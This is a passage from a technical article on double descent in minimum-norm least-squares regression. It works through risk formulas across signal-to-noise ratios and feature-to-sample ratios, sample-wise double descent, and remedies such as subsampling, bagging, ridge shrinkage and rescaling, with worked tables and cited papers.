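For γ > 1 there are n measured directions, and their SNRs average to the overall SNR. Individual SNRs range from (1 − 1/√γ)² to (1 + 1/√γ)² times that average, and the spread is widest near γ = 1. If the overall SNR is 4, the worst direction has an SNR of about 0.009 at γ = 1.1, so the model fits almost pure noise as if it were signal. The worst SNR rises to 0.34 at γ = 2, and beyond γ = 4 every measured direction has an SNR above 1.

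With many more features than samples, the samples are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so all n directions they span have about the same SNR as the data as a whole. Fitting the responses exactly then helps in all of these directions if that SNR is above 1 and hurts in all of them if it is below 1.

*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) uses rows of a Fourier matrix as samples, which makes the samples exactly perpendicular. With signal strength 1, noise variance σ² on the same scale, and all the features in use, the limiting risk is 1 − (1 − σ²)/γ. This is below the null risk of 1 exactly when the SNR is above 1, whatever the number of samples. Gaussian samples need a higher SNR, above γ/(γ − 1), because they are not exactly perpendicular.

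### The lowest point beyond the threshold

Above γ = 1 the limiting risk has slope r²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)². Setting this to zero and taking square roots gives r/γ = σ/(γ − 1), so the minimum is at

γ = r/(r − σ) = √SNR/(√SNR − 1).

It exists only if r > σ. At this point the bias is rσ and the variance is σ(r − σ), so the risk is

2rσ − σ²,

which is lower than the null risk by

r² − 2rσ + σ² = (r − σ)².

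As a share of the null risk, the gain is (1 − 1/√SNR)². The table shows how the landmarks move.

| SNR | Below the threshold, beats zero if γ is under | Above the threshold, beats zero if γ is over | Lowest risk above the threshold at γ = | Null risk removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | never | no minimum | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | never | no minimum | none |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 5.45 | 3% |
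| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 3.41 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 25 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 81% |

The minimum moves towards the threshold as the signal gets stronger. With little noise, the variance spike is narrow, and just past it additional features raise the risk mainly because the fit captures less of the signal. With an SNR only slightly above 1, the minimum lies far out and is so shallow that it is easy to miss. At an SNR of 1.5 with σ² = 1, its depth is 0.05, about 2% of the test error. With 200 samples, chance differences in how much of β the samples capture have a standard deviation of about 0.025, half that depth.

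### Below 1, equal to 1, above 1

For γ > 1, the gap between the limiting risk and the null risk is

σ²/(γ − 1) − r²/γ.

Its sign and its size at large γ separate the three cases.

If the SNR is below 1, the risk stays above the null risk everywhere beyond the threshold. It falls as γ grows and approaches the null risk, with a gap of about (σ² − r²)/γ when γ is large. For example, with r² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the null risk is 0.25, and the limiting risk is 1.125 at γ = 2, 0.336 at γ = 10 and 0.258 at γ = 100. Every interpolating fit is therefore worse than having no model, even though the curve looks like a long and successful second descent on a plot. The risk improves only because the estimate shrinks towards zero.

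At an SNR of exactly 1, the ridgeless risk exceeds the risk of always predicting zero by σ²/(γ(γ − 1)). The risk still falls as γ grows past 1, and this gap stays positive but closes much faster than at lower SNRs. With σ² = 1, it is 0.5 at γ = 2 and 0.011 at γ = 10, where the fit is only slightly worse than predicting zero.

When the SNR is above 1, the risk falls from its peak as γ grows, crosses the null risk at γ = SNR/(SNR − 1) and reaches its minimum. It then rises slowly toward the null risk, staying below it by about (r² − σ²)/γ for large γ. At an SNR of 4, the risk is 25% below the null risk at γ = 2 and still 7% below it at γ = 10.

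In this model, a test error that falls as features are added beyond the threshold is weak evidence of a good fit, because the error starts with the same steep fall in all three cases. Comparing the error with the null risk distinguishes the cases.

### A worked case: SNR = 4

Let r² = 4 and σ² = 1, so that ω = 0.8 and the null risk is 4. The risk is 4, minus the signal the estimator captures, plus the error that noise adds.

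| γ | Signal captured | Noise let in | Risk | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| 1.1 | 3.64 | 10 | 10.4 | −1.27 |
| 4/3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 0.06 |

Noise adds the same amount to the risk at γ = 0.5 and γ = 2. The risk is 3 at γ = 2, compared with 1 at γ = 0.5, only because the interpolating fit cannot recover half of the signal.

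At an SNR of 4, the best interpolating fit explains 20% of the response's variance, while someone who knew β could explain 80%. Ordinary least squares also explains 20% at γ = 0.75, or three features for every four samples. The second descent therefore lowers the risk after the peak, but the best interpolating fit beats only least-squares fits with a γ above 0.75. For any SNR above 1, least squares matches the best interpolating fit at γ = 1 − 1/(2√SNR).

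In *Mitigating multiple descents*, Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2022) plot this same case as test error, which adds the noise variance of 1 to every value. Their null predictor has an error of 5 and the minimum beyond the threshold is 4, so the best interpolating fit removes a fifth of the error instead of a quarter.

### Agreement between fits on different data

Noise also makes fits irreproducible. If two people draw separate data sets from the same model, how similar are their estimates? Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, answer this for two-layer linear networks, in which the first layer's weights end up proportional to a least-squares estimate. Written in terms of γ, the correlation between two independently trained sets of weights is

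SNR/(SNR + γ/(1 − γ)) when γ < 1,

(1/γ)·SNR/(SNR + γ/(γ − 1)) when γ > 1.

The fraction involving the SNR is the share of the estimate's squared norm that comes from signal. The factor 1/γ appears above the threshold because two data sets then measure different parts of β. The correlation is always one half at the break-even ratio γ = ω. It drops to zero at γ = 1, where each estimate consists almost entirely of noise from its own data set.

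A stronger signal raises the agreement at every γ. Beyond the threshold, the formula for agreement peaks at γ = 1 + √(1 − ω), but the fits predict best at a different γ. For an SNR of 4, agreement peaks at γ = 1.45, where the correlation is 0.38 but the fit does only slightly better than predicting zero. The risk is lowest at γ = 2, where the correlation is 0.33. Umar and Laio also conclude that closer agreement need not mean lower error. In their simulations of networks with 200 inputs, the average test error over 50 runs followed the theoretical curves.

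### The second descent never wins

In this model the risk is lowest when γ is near 0, where each coefficient has many samples to determine it and the risk goes to zero. No interpolating fit can match that. Van der Voort's master's thesis, *Mathematics of Double Descent* (2022), gives a short proof in terms of test error. As γ goes to 0, the test error approaches σ². Beyond the threshold, the variance and the noise in the new response add up to σ²γ/(γ − 1), which is always more than σ², and the bias adds to that.

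Van der Voort's thesis distinguishes "benign" overfitting, where an interpolating fit comes close to the best possible error, from "beneficial" overfitting, a term van der Voort coined for cases where the lowest error on the whole curve lies beyond the threshold. In the isotropic model with every relevant feature included, overfitting is never beneficial, whatever the SNR, and it is close to benign only when there is hardly any noise. The lowest interpolating risk is 2/√SNR − 1/SNR times the null risk, so reaching 2% of the null risk requires an SNR of about 10,000.

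In this setting, a small γ means that a few features carry the whole signal and the model contains exactly those features. Deleting columns from a large data set does not produce that situation, so these results do not show that small models are better in general.

### What moves along the horizontal axis

Each γ on the curve corresponds to a different regression problem, because r² stays fixed while the number of features that affect the response grows. An analyst with one data set therefore can't move along the curve by adding columns.

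*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) proves a theorem that covers problems of this kind, with different aspect ratios and the same SNR, and interprets equal SNR as equally hard regression. This is right only in the sense that the ceiling on R² is the same for all of them, because ω is the same. The number of unknowns per sample differs, and so does the risk that least squares can achieve.

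The curve therefore doesn't directly show whether to add more features to a given model. If the true problem stays the same and the model uses more and more of the problem's features, the lowest risk can lie beyond the threshold, as Belkin and colleagues showed for strong signals and features added at random. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao warns against reading too much into the return to the null risk at large γ, which is specific to this linear model and estimator. Deep networks, by contrast, can learn features and exploit structure in their inputs.

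Adding a feature also has a different effect once γ exceeds 1. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, prove that for p > n the minimum-norm fit gives the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step combines the p features into n new ones, using the singular vectors of X and ignoring the responses, and the second runs ordinary least squares on those n. An added feature therefore changes the n combinations but not the number of fitted coefficients, whereas below γ = 1 it adds a coefficient to fit.

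Curth and colleagues varied the two quantities separately, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with random nonlinear features. Test error fell and then rose as they fitted more combinations, and it fell as they added features while keeping the number of combinations fixed. By changing when they switched from one kind of growth to the other, they could move the peak away from p = n or create several peaks. They conclude that the peak has no inherent link to the interpolation threshold. That holds for the wider family of procedures they studied, some of which fit fewer combinations than the data allow. The ridgeless fit always uses as many combinations as it can, so it switches at p = n and its peak stays there.

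One way to move along the isotropic curve without changing the underlying problem is to vary the number of samples while keeping the features and coefficients fixed.

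## Why can more data make the fit worse?

When only the number of samples grows, the risk formula becomes a learning curve for a single regression problem. Let δ = n/p be the number of samples per feature, the inverse of γ. The limiting risk is

r²(1 − δ) + σ²δ/(1 − δ) when δ < 1,

σ²/(δ − 1) when δ > 1.

With 400 features, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the SNR is 4. With no data, the estimate is zero and the risk is 4. The risk falls to 3.33 at 100 samples and 3 at 200, then climbs to 4 at 300 and 9.4 at 360, and peaks at 400. It falls back to 4 at 500 samples and 3 at 533, so going from 200 samples to 533 doesn't lower the risk. This fall, rise and fall with the sample size is called sample-wise double descent.

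Below δ = 1 the slope of the risk is σ²/(1 − δ)² − r². At δ = 0 the slope is σ² − r², so the first samples help only if the SNR is above 1. The exact Gaussian formula gives nearly the same condition: the first sample captures r²/p of the signal on average and adds σ²/(p − 2) of noise. When the SNR is above 1, the risk bottoms out at

δ = 1 − 1/√SNR,

which is the minimum from the previous section expressed in samples per feature. From there it rises until n = p.

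When the SNR is 1 or less, the risk rises from the first sample until there are as many samples as features. Least squares beats predicting zero only if γ < ω = SNR/(SNR + 1). With 400 features, that takes more than 800 samples at an SNR of 1 and more than 2,000 at an SNR of 0.25.

### What one more sample does

In the earlier example with two features, the true coefficients are (2, 1), the sample (1, 2) has response 5, and the minimum-norm fit is (1, 2). The squared distance between the fit and the truth is 2. If we add a second sample, (2, 3), with the noiseless response 2·2 + 1·3 = 7, the only weights that fit both responses are (−1, 3), and their squared distance from the truth is 13.

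The old fit predicted 8 for the new sample, an error of 1. To keep matching the first sample, the weights could move only along (0.4, −0.2), the part of (2, 3) perpendicular to (1, 2). Because this part is short, correcting the error took a step of length 2.24. Without the noise in the first response, the second sample would have taken the fit exactly to (2, 1).

In general, let u be the part of the new feature vector x at right angles to all the earlier ones, and D its length. If β̂ is the old fit, the new one is

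β̂ + ((y − xᵀβ̂)/D²)u.

This step recovers the component of β along u, which lowers the bias by r²/p on average. It also brings in noise, both from the new response and from the old fit's prediction at x. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, calculated the total. If V is the current variance divided by σ², the next sample raises V by about

(1 + V)/(p − n).

The 1 stands for the noise in the new response and V for the noise already in the fit. The noise therefore compounds, and it grows fastest when few unused dimensions are left. Treating n as continuous turns this rule into a differential equation whose solution is δ/(1 − δ), the variance term in the formula. The argument is heuristic because it replaces D² with its average, p − n.

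In the example with 400 features, each sample lowers the bias by 0.01. At 200 samples the variance V is 1, so the next sample adds 2/200 = 0.01 to it, which cancels the drop in bias. At 300 samples the next one adds 0.04, and at 390 it adds 4, which equals the null risk.

Nakkiran simulated 1,000 Gaussian features with ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, an SNR of 100, and averaged over 50 trials. As the sample size grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak at 1,000 samples and fell again, closely matching the formulas. In the formulas, the lowest risk before the peak is 0.19, at 900 samples, against a null risk of 1. The risk is back to 1 at 990 samples and doesn't return to 0.19 until about 1,053. With so little noise, the harmful range is narrow, but the risk rises sharply within it.

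Nakkiran also averages over the features when separating bias from variance. The bias is then r²(1 − δ)², and the remaining r²δ(1 − δ) of missed signal counts as variance. The total risk is the same.

More data can also increase the risk in individual data sets. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives central limit theorems for the risk, so confidence intervals at two sample sizes can be compared. With 400 features and an SNR of 4, the risk is 3 at 200 samples and 4 at 300, with a standard deviation across data sets of only about 0.14 at both sizes.

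### Throwing data away

The simplest fix is to discard some samples. At an SNR of 4, randomly discarding samples until γ = 2 lowers the risk to 3σ² for any data set with γ between 0.75 and 2. For example, with 400 features and 500 samples, fitting only 200 of the samples lowers the risk from 4σ² to 3σ². At an SNR of 100, discarding samples helps only when γ is between 0.95 and 1.11.

If the SNR is 1 or less, the risk has no dip before the peak that we could return to by discarding some of the data. When γ exceeds ω, the best choice is then to discard all of it and predict zero.

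The harm comes from the minimum-norm estimator, which has to fit every extra sample exactly. The samples do contain information about β, but near γ = 1 exact fitting raises the risk more than this information lowers it. Leaving out some samples helps because the fit no longer passes through their responses.

### Choosing how much to discard

The right amount depends on the SNR, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Patil and colleagues use cross-validation instead, in what they call the zero-step procedure:

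1. Set aside a small validation set, whose share of the data shrinks to zero as n grows.
2. Fit the model to random subsamples of the remaining data, over a grid of subsample sizes.
3. Estimate the test error of each fit on the validation set.
4. Keep the fit with the lowest estimate.

The grid can also include the zero predictor, which keeps the risk from exceeding the null risk in large samples. Since a subsample of size k has aspect ratio p/k, the procedure considers aspect ratios of γ or higher. In the proportional limit, the risk of the chosen fit is no higher than the lowest risk at any of these ratios. This bound never decreases as γ increases, so it has no peak.

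The theorem assumes that the base method's risk converges to a fixed function of the aspect ratio, but it doesn't assume a linear model. The function may go to infinity at a point such as γ = 1, but it must be continuous where it is lowest. The loss must be convex in the prediction, as squared error is, and the data must have tails thin enough for validation errors to be informative. Ridgeless least squares meets the condition on the risk in the linear models that Hastie and colleagues studied.

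The proof is harder for fits near the interpolation threshold because their risk can be arbitrarily large, and so can the absolute error in estimating it. Patil and colleagues therefore bound the relative error, which stays small. If a fit's risk is very large, an estimate within 10% of it is also very large, so the procedure won't choose that fit by mistake.

They tested the procedure on 1,000 samples, holding out 100 for validation, and varied the number of features from 100 to 10,000. At SNRs of 4 and 1, the average risk over 100 data sets never fell as the feature-to-sample ratio γ increased. At some ratios the chosen fit did slightly worse than ridgeless least squares on all 1,000 samples, because it had at most 900 to train on. They report that this gap vanishes with more data, for instance at 2,500 samples.

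### Fitting the residuals

Patil and colleagues' one-step variant uses some of the discarded samples. It fits the model to one subsample, computes the residuals of that fit on a separate subsample, and adds a minimum-norm fit of those residuals to the first fit. Cross-validation chooses both subsample sizes.

The second fit is a regression problem in its own right. Its noise variance is still σ², but the coefficients it has to estimate are β minus the first estimate, and their squared length is the risk of the first fit, R₁. With isotropic features and δ₂ samples per feature in the second subsample, the limiting risk for δ₂ < 1 is therefore

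R₁(1 − δ₂) + σ²δ₂/(1 − δ₂).

At an SNR of 4 with 400 features, the first fit does best with 200 samples, which gives a risk of 3. The second fit then has an SNR of 3, so it does best with 1 − 1/√3 ≈ 0.42 samples per feature, or 169 samples. This lowers the risk to 2√3 − 1 ≈ 2.46. The procedure's lowest risk stays at 2.46 between 369 and 562 samples. With more than 562, ordinary least squares on all the data has a lower risk.

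This flat stretch exists only for SNRs between 1 and about 10.70. As the SNR rises, the ideal pair of fits needs more samples, from 0.92 per feature at an SNR of 4 to 1.27 at 10.70. At that SNR and sample size, ordinary least squares on all the data has the same risk as the pair, so the flat stretch shrinks to a point. At higher SNRs, least squares already has lower risk by the time there are enough samples for the ideal pair. At an SNR of 1 or less, the second fit never helps, so the one-step and zero-step procedures have the same limiting risk.

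The general one-step theorem has assumptions like those of the zero-step theorem, but they concern the risk as a function of both subsample ratios. The explicit figures above also require a linear model with isotropic features and a single pair of subsamples.

### Averaging many subsamples

Another way to use all the data is bagging, which fits many subsamples and averages the results. Suppose there are 400 samples and 400 features, with r² = 4 and σ² = 1, and the samples are split in half. The fit to each half has a risk of 3. Each fit recovers half of β on average, so its mean error is −β/2, which has squared length 1. The errors of the two fits share this mean but are otherwise independent, so the risk of their average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The ridgeless fit to all 400 samples has infinite expected risk.

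Overlapping subsamples lower the risk further, and averaging the fits from every possible subsample of 200 brings the limiting risk down to 1.67. For M subsamples drawn at random, Patil and colleagues show that the excess over this value is proportional to 1/M, so ten subsamples give about 1.80. They left the limiting risk of such averages as an open problem, which *Bagging in overparameterized learning* (2022) addressed for both ridge and ridgeless fits.

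The value of 1.67 is also the risk of a ridge regression on all 400 samples. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* proves that averaging ridgeless fits over all subsamples of size k is equivalent, in the proportional limit, to ridge regression on the full data with a particular penalty. For isotropic features, solving the equations in the theorem gives

λ = (p/k − 1)(1 − k/n) for k < p.

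With n = p = 400 and k = 200, the equivalent penalty is 0.5. If each subsample has more samples than features, the equivalent penalty is zero, and averaging the fits does no better than ordinary least squares on all the data.

The equivalence is easiest to see with unlimited data. The ridgeless fit to each subsample of size k recovers a random k-dimensional part of β, and averaging over all subsamples gives (k/p)β. Ridge regression with unlimited isotropic data gives β/(1 + λ). The two agree when λ = p/k − 1, the limit of the formula as n grows. A single ridgeless fit misses the part of β in its null space, but the null spaces differ between subsamples, so averaging the fits shrinks β instead.

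The theorem covers any relationship between features and response, linear or not. The response must have a bounded moment of order slightly above four. The features must be linear combinations of independent variables that meet a similar condition, and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix must stay between two positive constants. Individual predictions agree for any number of subsamples, but the risks agree only when the average includes all subsamples.

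An analyst can also combine the two methods. *Subsample Ridge Ensembles* (2023) shows that the best average of ridgeless fits has the same risk as the best ridge regression, as does a straight line of combinations between them. In the example with 400 samples and 400 features, the lowest risk comes from subsamples of about 244 with no penalty, subsamples of about 303 with a penalty of 0.125, or all the data with a penalty of 0.25.

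The matching penalty can be found from the data without knowing the covariance matrix. The method computes the scaled trace of the inverse Gram matrix on the subsamples, then adjusts the ridge penalty until the corresponding trace for the full data matches. On three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, penalties found this way gave closely matching results.

The equivalence also helped to prove that the risk of ridge regression with the best penalty can't fall as γ grows. For a fixed subsample ratio, the risk of the averaged ridgeless fit increases with γ, and a larger γ leaves fewer subsample ratios to choose from. The averaged fit's lowest achievable risk therefore can't fall as γ grows, and by the equivalence the same holds for ridge regression. The proof keeps the SNR and how the signal is spread over the covariance directions fixed. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization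 for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, extended the result to test data with a different distribution from the training data. They also showed that with a poorly chosen penalty the risk can still be non-monotone.

The link to an added penalty doesn't hold for every method. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, and a "lassoless" fit is the limit of the lasso as its penalty goes to zero. *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators* (2024) reports experiments in which the best average of lassoless fits differed from the best single lasso fit on all the data.

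### Monotone but not optimal

The table compares the limiting risks for 400 isotropic features, r² = 4 and σ² = 1. Each repair uses the best subsample sizes, chosen as if the SNR were known.

| Samples | γ | Ridgeless, all data | Best single subsample | One-step | Best average over subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| 200 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.56 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 4 | 3 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
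| 400 | 1 | infinite | 3 | 2.46 | 1.56 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 2.46 | 1.24 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Discarding data removes the peak, but the risk then stays at 3 from 200 to 533 samples. Averaging over subsamples instead lowers the risk with every added sample. The general guarantee that Patil and colleagues derive from monotonicity is loose. It limits the test error to at most 1 + SNR times the lowest possible, which is a factor of 5 in this example.

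Choosing the subsample size by validation also requires many held-out samples when the signal is weak. At an SNR of 1.5, the best interpolating fit barely improves on predicting zero, and a validation set of Gaussian data would need more than 7,000 samples for that improvement to exceed two standard errors.

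## How much does interpolation lose to shrinkage?

At an SNR of 4, with twice as many features as samples, the interpolating fit has a risk of 3σ², compared with 4σ² for always predicting zero. Averaging fits over many subsamples lowers the risk to 2.56σ². Ridge regression on all the data achieves the same risk by shrinking the estimate, much more in some directions than in others.

### A Wiener coefficient for each direction

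The minimum-norm fit is the sum of (uᵢᵀy/sᵢ)vᵢ over the singular directions of X. Ridge regression multiplies each term by a factor:

β̂_λ = sum of aᵢ(uᵢᵀy/sᵢ)vᵢ, with aᵢ = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + nλ).

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate along each singular direction by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for large singular values and close to 0 for tiny ones. Ridgeless regression sets every factor to 1.

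Each uᵢᵀy/sᵢ is a noisy measurement of β along vᵢ, with a signal-to-noise ratio of SNRᵢ = (sᵢ²/p)·SNR in the isotropic model. The best factor is therefore that direction's Wiener coefficient

ωᵢ = SNRᵢ/(1 + SNRᵢ) = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + p/SNR).

This has the same form as the ridge factor. The two agree in every direction at once if nλ = p/SNR, which gives the best penalty:

λ* = γ/SNR.

A single ridge penalty can set all the shrinkage factors correctly because SNRᵢ is proportional to sᵢ². This proportionality requires β to have no preferred direction relative to the features.

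In the small example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the SNR is 5 and γ is 2, so λ* = 0.4. The one measured direction has an SNR of 12.5 and a Wiener coefficient of 0.926, so the ridge estimate is 0.926 times (1, 2).

Bandeira and colleagues derive the same factors from Bayesian statistics. They assume the coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance τ², which here is r²/p. The ridge estimate with nλ = σ²/τ² is then the most probable β given the data. It is also the mean of β given the data, so no other estimator, linear or nonlinear, has a lower expected squared error under that assumption. If β is mostly zeros, a method that exploits this, such as the lasso, can do better.

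Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. In Advani and colleagues' units, training for time t multiplies the estimate along a direction with eigenvalue s by 1 − e^(−st). This factor also lies between 0 and 1 and is smallest in the poorly measured directions.

### Why the peak disappears

The expected squared error along a measured direction is σ²/sᵢ² without shrinkage and ωᵢσ²/sᵢ² with the Wiener coefficient ωᵢ. In a direction with an SNR of 0.1, ωᵢ is 1/11, so the unshrunk estimate has 11 times the error of the shrunk one.

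Directions with a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) are common near the interpolation threshold. At γ = 1 and an overall SNR of 4, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts 31% of directions below an SNR of 1, where ignoring the measurement would be better than using it unshrunk, and about 10% below 0.1. At γ = 1.1, ridge regression with the best penalty keeps less than 1% of the estimate in the worst direction and 94% in the best one, while the interpolating fit keeps the full estimate in both.

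The error along a direction with the best factor can also be written as

ωᵢσ²/sᵢ² = σ²/(sᵢ² + p/SNR).

As sᵢ goes to zero, the best ridge fit's error in direction i approaches but never exceeds r²/p, the error from ignoring that direction, while the interpolator's error, σ²/sᵢ², grows without bound. Directions in the null space have sᵢ = 0 and contribute exactly r²/p each. The p terms add up to at most r², so the best ridge fit never does worse than predicting zero, and its risk has no peak.

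*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) uses this sum to prove that, with the best ridge penalty, adding samples never increases the risk averaged over data sets. Adding a row to X cannot lower any of its singular values, so no term in the sum can increase. The theorem holds for isotropic Gaussian features, any fixed β and any finite n and p. The paper's penalty is nλ in the notation used here, and its best value, pσ²/r², does not depend on the number of samples.

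The risk also never rises with more data when the penalty is larger than the best one, but the theorem doesn't extend to smaller penalties. It also doesn't extend to all data, since Nakkiran and colleagues construct an example with non-Gaussian features and unequal noise variances in which the best-tuned ridge fit gets worse with an extra sample.

### The risk with the best penalty

To get the limiting risk, write the sum in terms of the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, which are sᵢ²/n. Let m(−λ) be the average, over all p eigenvalues, of 1/(eigenvalue + λ). In the proportional limit,

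m(−λ) = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ).

The risk of the best ridge fit then converges to

σ²γm(−λ*).

Hastie and colleagues prove this under the same conditions as their ridgeless theorem. When γ = 2, the SNR is 4 and σ² = 1, the best ridge penalty is 0.5, which gives m(−0.5) = 1.281 and a risk of 2.56.

Some algebra puts the result in a more familiar form. If R is the optimal risk, then

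R = r²τ²/(r² + τ²), where τ² = γ(σ² + R).

The right-hand side is the error of ideal shrinkage for a single measurement with signal variance r² and noise variance τ². τ² includes R because errors in estimating the other coefficients add noise to the measurement of each coefficient. In the example, τ² is 7.12, so ridge regression has the same error as ideal shrinkage of a single measurement with an SNR of 0.56.

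Han and Xu (2023) prove in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* that the distribution of the ridgeless fit matches that of a ridge estimator, with a positive penalty, in a simpler problem with one Gaussian measurement per coefficient. This makes precise the idea that choosing the smallest-norm solution is a form of regularisation. The interpolator therefore gets some shrinkage without an explicit penalty, but in the isotropic model this is never enough to minimise the risk.

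### Rescaling the interpolator

A much cruder remedy is to multiply the whole interpolating fit by one number, c. The risk of cβ̂ is

c²E‖β̂‖² − 2cE[β̂ᵀβ] + r².

For γ > 1, E[β̂ᵀβ] tends to r²/γ, the part of the signal that the samples capture. The limit of E‖β̂‖² is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), as Hastie and colleagues found. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c = SNR(γ − 1)/(SNR(γ − 1) + γ),

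and the risk at this value is r²(1 − c/γ).

*Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) gives a general expression for the best c that reduces to this one for isotropic features. In that case, the best c is 1 without noise, because there is no noise to reduce by shrinking, and below 1 with noise. The paper mainly studies strongly uneven features for which the best c is above 1.

As γ grows, c tends to the Wiener coefficient ω = SNR/(SNR + 1). Every measured direction then has nearly the same SNR, so all the ωᵢ are close to ω and a single factor does almost as well as n separate ones.

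For γ < 1, the same calculation gives a scaling factor of c = SNR(1 − γ)/(SNR(1 − γ) + γ) and a risk of r²(1 − c). The factor falls to 0 at γ = 1, so the rescaled fit becomes the zero predictor. Near this threshold the SNRs of the directions are very uneven, so a single factor is a poor substitute for shrinking each direction by its own amount. The table shows the limiting risks for r² = 4 and σ² = 1, where the null risk is 4.

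| γ | λ* | Ridgeless | Best single rescaling | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.25 | infinite | 4 | 1.56 |
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 4 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.71 | 3.69 | 3.69 |

At γ = 2 the best scaling factor c is 2/3. The interpolator's risk is 3, of which 2 comes from the signal in the null space, and neither rescaling nor ridge regression can recover any of that signal. The remaining 1 comes from fitted noise. Rescaling reduces this part to 0.67 and ridge regression reduces it to 0.56, so rescaling alone achieves about three quarters of ridge regression's improvement.

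Rescaling also changes where the second descent ends. The rescaled fit removes a share c/γ of the null risk, which equals the correlation Umar and Laio calculated between fits to two separate data sets. The rescaled fit therefore predicts best at the ratio where independent fits agree most, γ = 1 + √(1 − ω). At an SNR of 4, this ratio is 1.45 and the risk there is 2.47, while the unscaled interpolator does best at γ = 2.

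Because c is positive at every SNR, the rescaled fit always beats predicting zero. Without rescaling, no interpolating fit does so when the SNR is below 1.

### When interpolation costs almost nothing

The loss from interpolating shrinks quickly as the signal gets stronger. The next table fixes γ at 2 and gives each risk as a percentage of the null risk. The last column gives the expected training error (mean squared residual) of the best ridge fit as a percentage of the noise variance.

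| SNR | Ridgeless | Best single rescaling | Best ridge | Ridge training error, % of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 450 | 94 | 91 | 82 |
| 1 | 150 | 83 | 78 | 56 |
| 4 | 75 | 67 | 64 | 28 |
| 25 | 54.0 | 53.7 | 53.5 | 7 |
| 100 | 51.00 | 50.98 | 50.96 | 2 |

When γ is large, interpolation loses about 1/SNR² of the risk reduction that the best ridge fit achieves, or 6% at an SNR of 4 and 1% at an SNR of 10. The loss also depends on γ. At an SNR of 100 and γ = 1.1, interpolation has a risk of 19.1σ² and the best ridge fit 14.8σ².

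The last column of the table conflicts with the common rule of thumb that a good model's residuals should be about as large as the noise. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) studied how much following that rule raises the risk when γ > 1. They looked for the lowest risk that any estimator can achieve if its training error is at least a given amount. They set r² to 1, so the SNR is 1/σ².

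The answer depends on a threshold, which is the training error of the best ridge fit. Below it, the constraint costs nothing. Above it, the lowest achievable risk rises. For small σ² the threshold is approximately

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ).

Once the training error exceeds a constant multiple of σ⁴, which is far below the noise variance σ², the excess risk is at least proportional to the training error.

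The σ⁴ arises because the squared residual contains two factors of σ². Along direction i, the best ridge fit leaves an average squared residual of σ²(1 − ωᵢ), and when the signal is strong, 1 − ωᵢ is about 1/SNRᵢ, which is also proportional to σ². The residuals are then much smaller than the noise because nearly all of the variation along that direction is signal, and a fit that left residuals the size of the noise would also leave out a good deal of signal.

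At γ = 2 and an SNR of 100, with σ² = 1, the best ridge fit has a risk of 50.96 and the interpolator 51.00. Raising the training error to the noise variance takes a ridge penalty of about nine times λ*, which gives a risk of 52.09. Compared with the best ridge fit, leaving the noise unfitted therefore adds about 30 times as much risk as fitting all of it.

Cheng and colleagues also calculate that, for small σ², the interpolator falls short of the best estimator by about σ⁴/(γ(1 − 1/γ)³). This gap shrinks as γ grows and becomes very large near the threshold. Their results cover all estimators that are linear in the responses and, if β and the noise are Gaussian, essentially all estimators. They prove similar results for correlated features if β has no preferred direction.

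Their title refers to the "necessity of interpolation", which is somewhat too strong for this model. When there is noise, the best estimator never fits the training data exactly. Good prediction at a high SNR requires a training error far below the noise level, and an exact fit, with zero training error, is close to that. At an SNR of 1 and γ = 2, the best fit leaves more than half of the noise variance in its residuals, and exact interpolation is worse than predicting zero.

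Cheng and colleagues suggest that some well-known examples of harmless overfitting may be partly due to clean labels. The makers of image benchmarks such as ImageNet often leave out images that human annotators disagreed on, which removes much of the label noise.

### Could a different interpolator do better?

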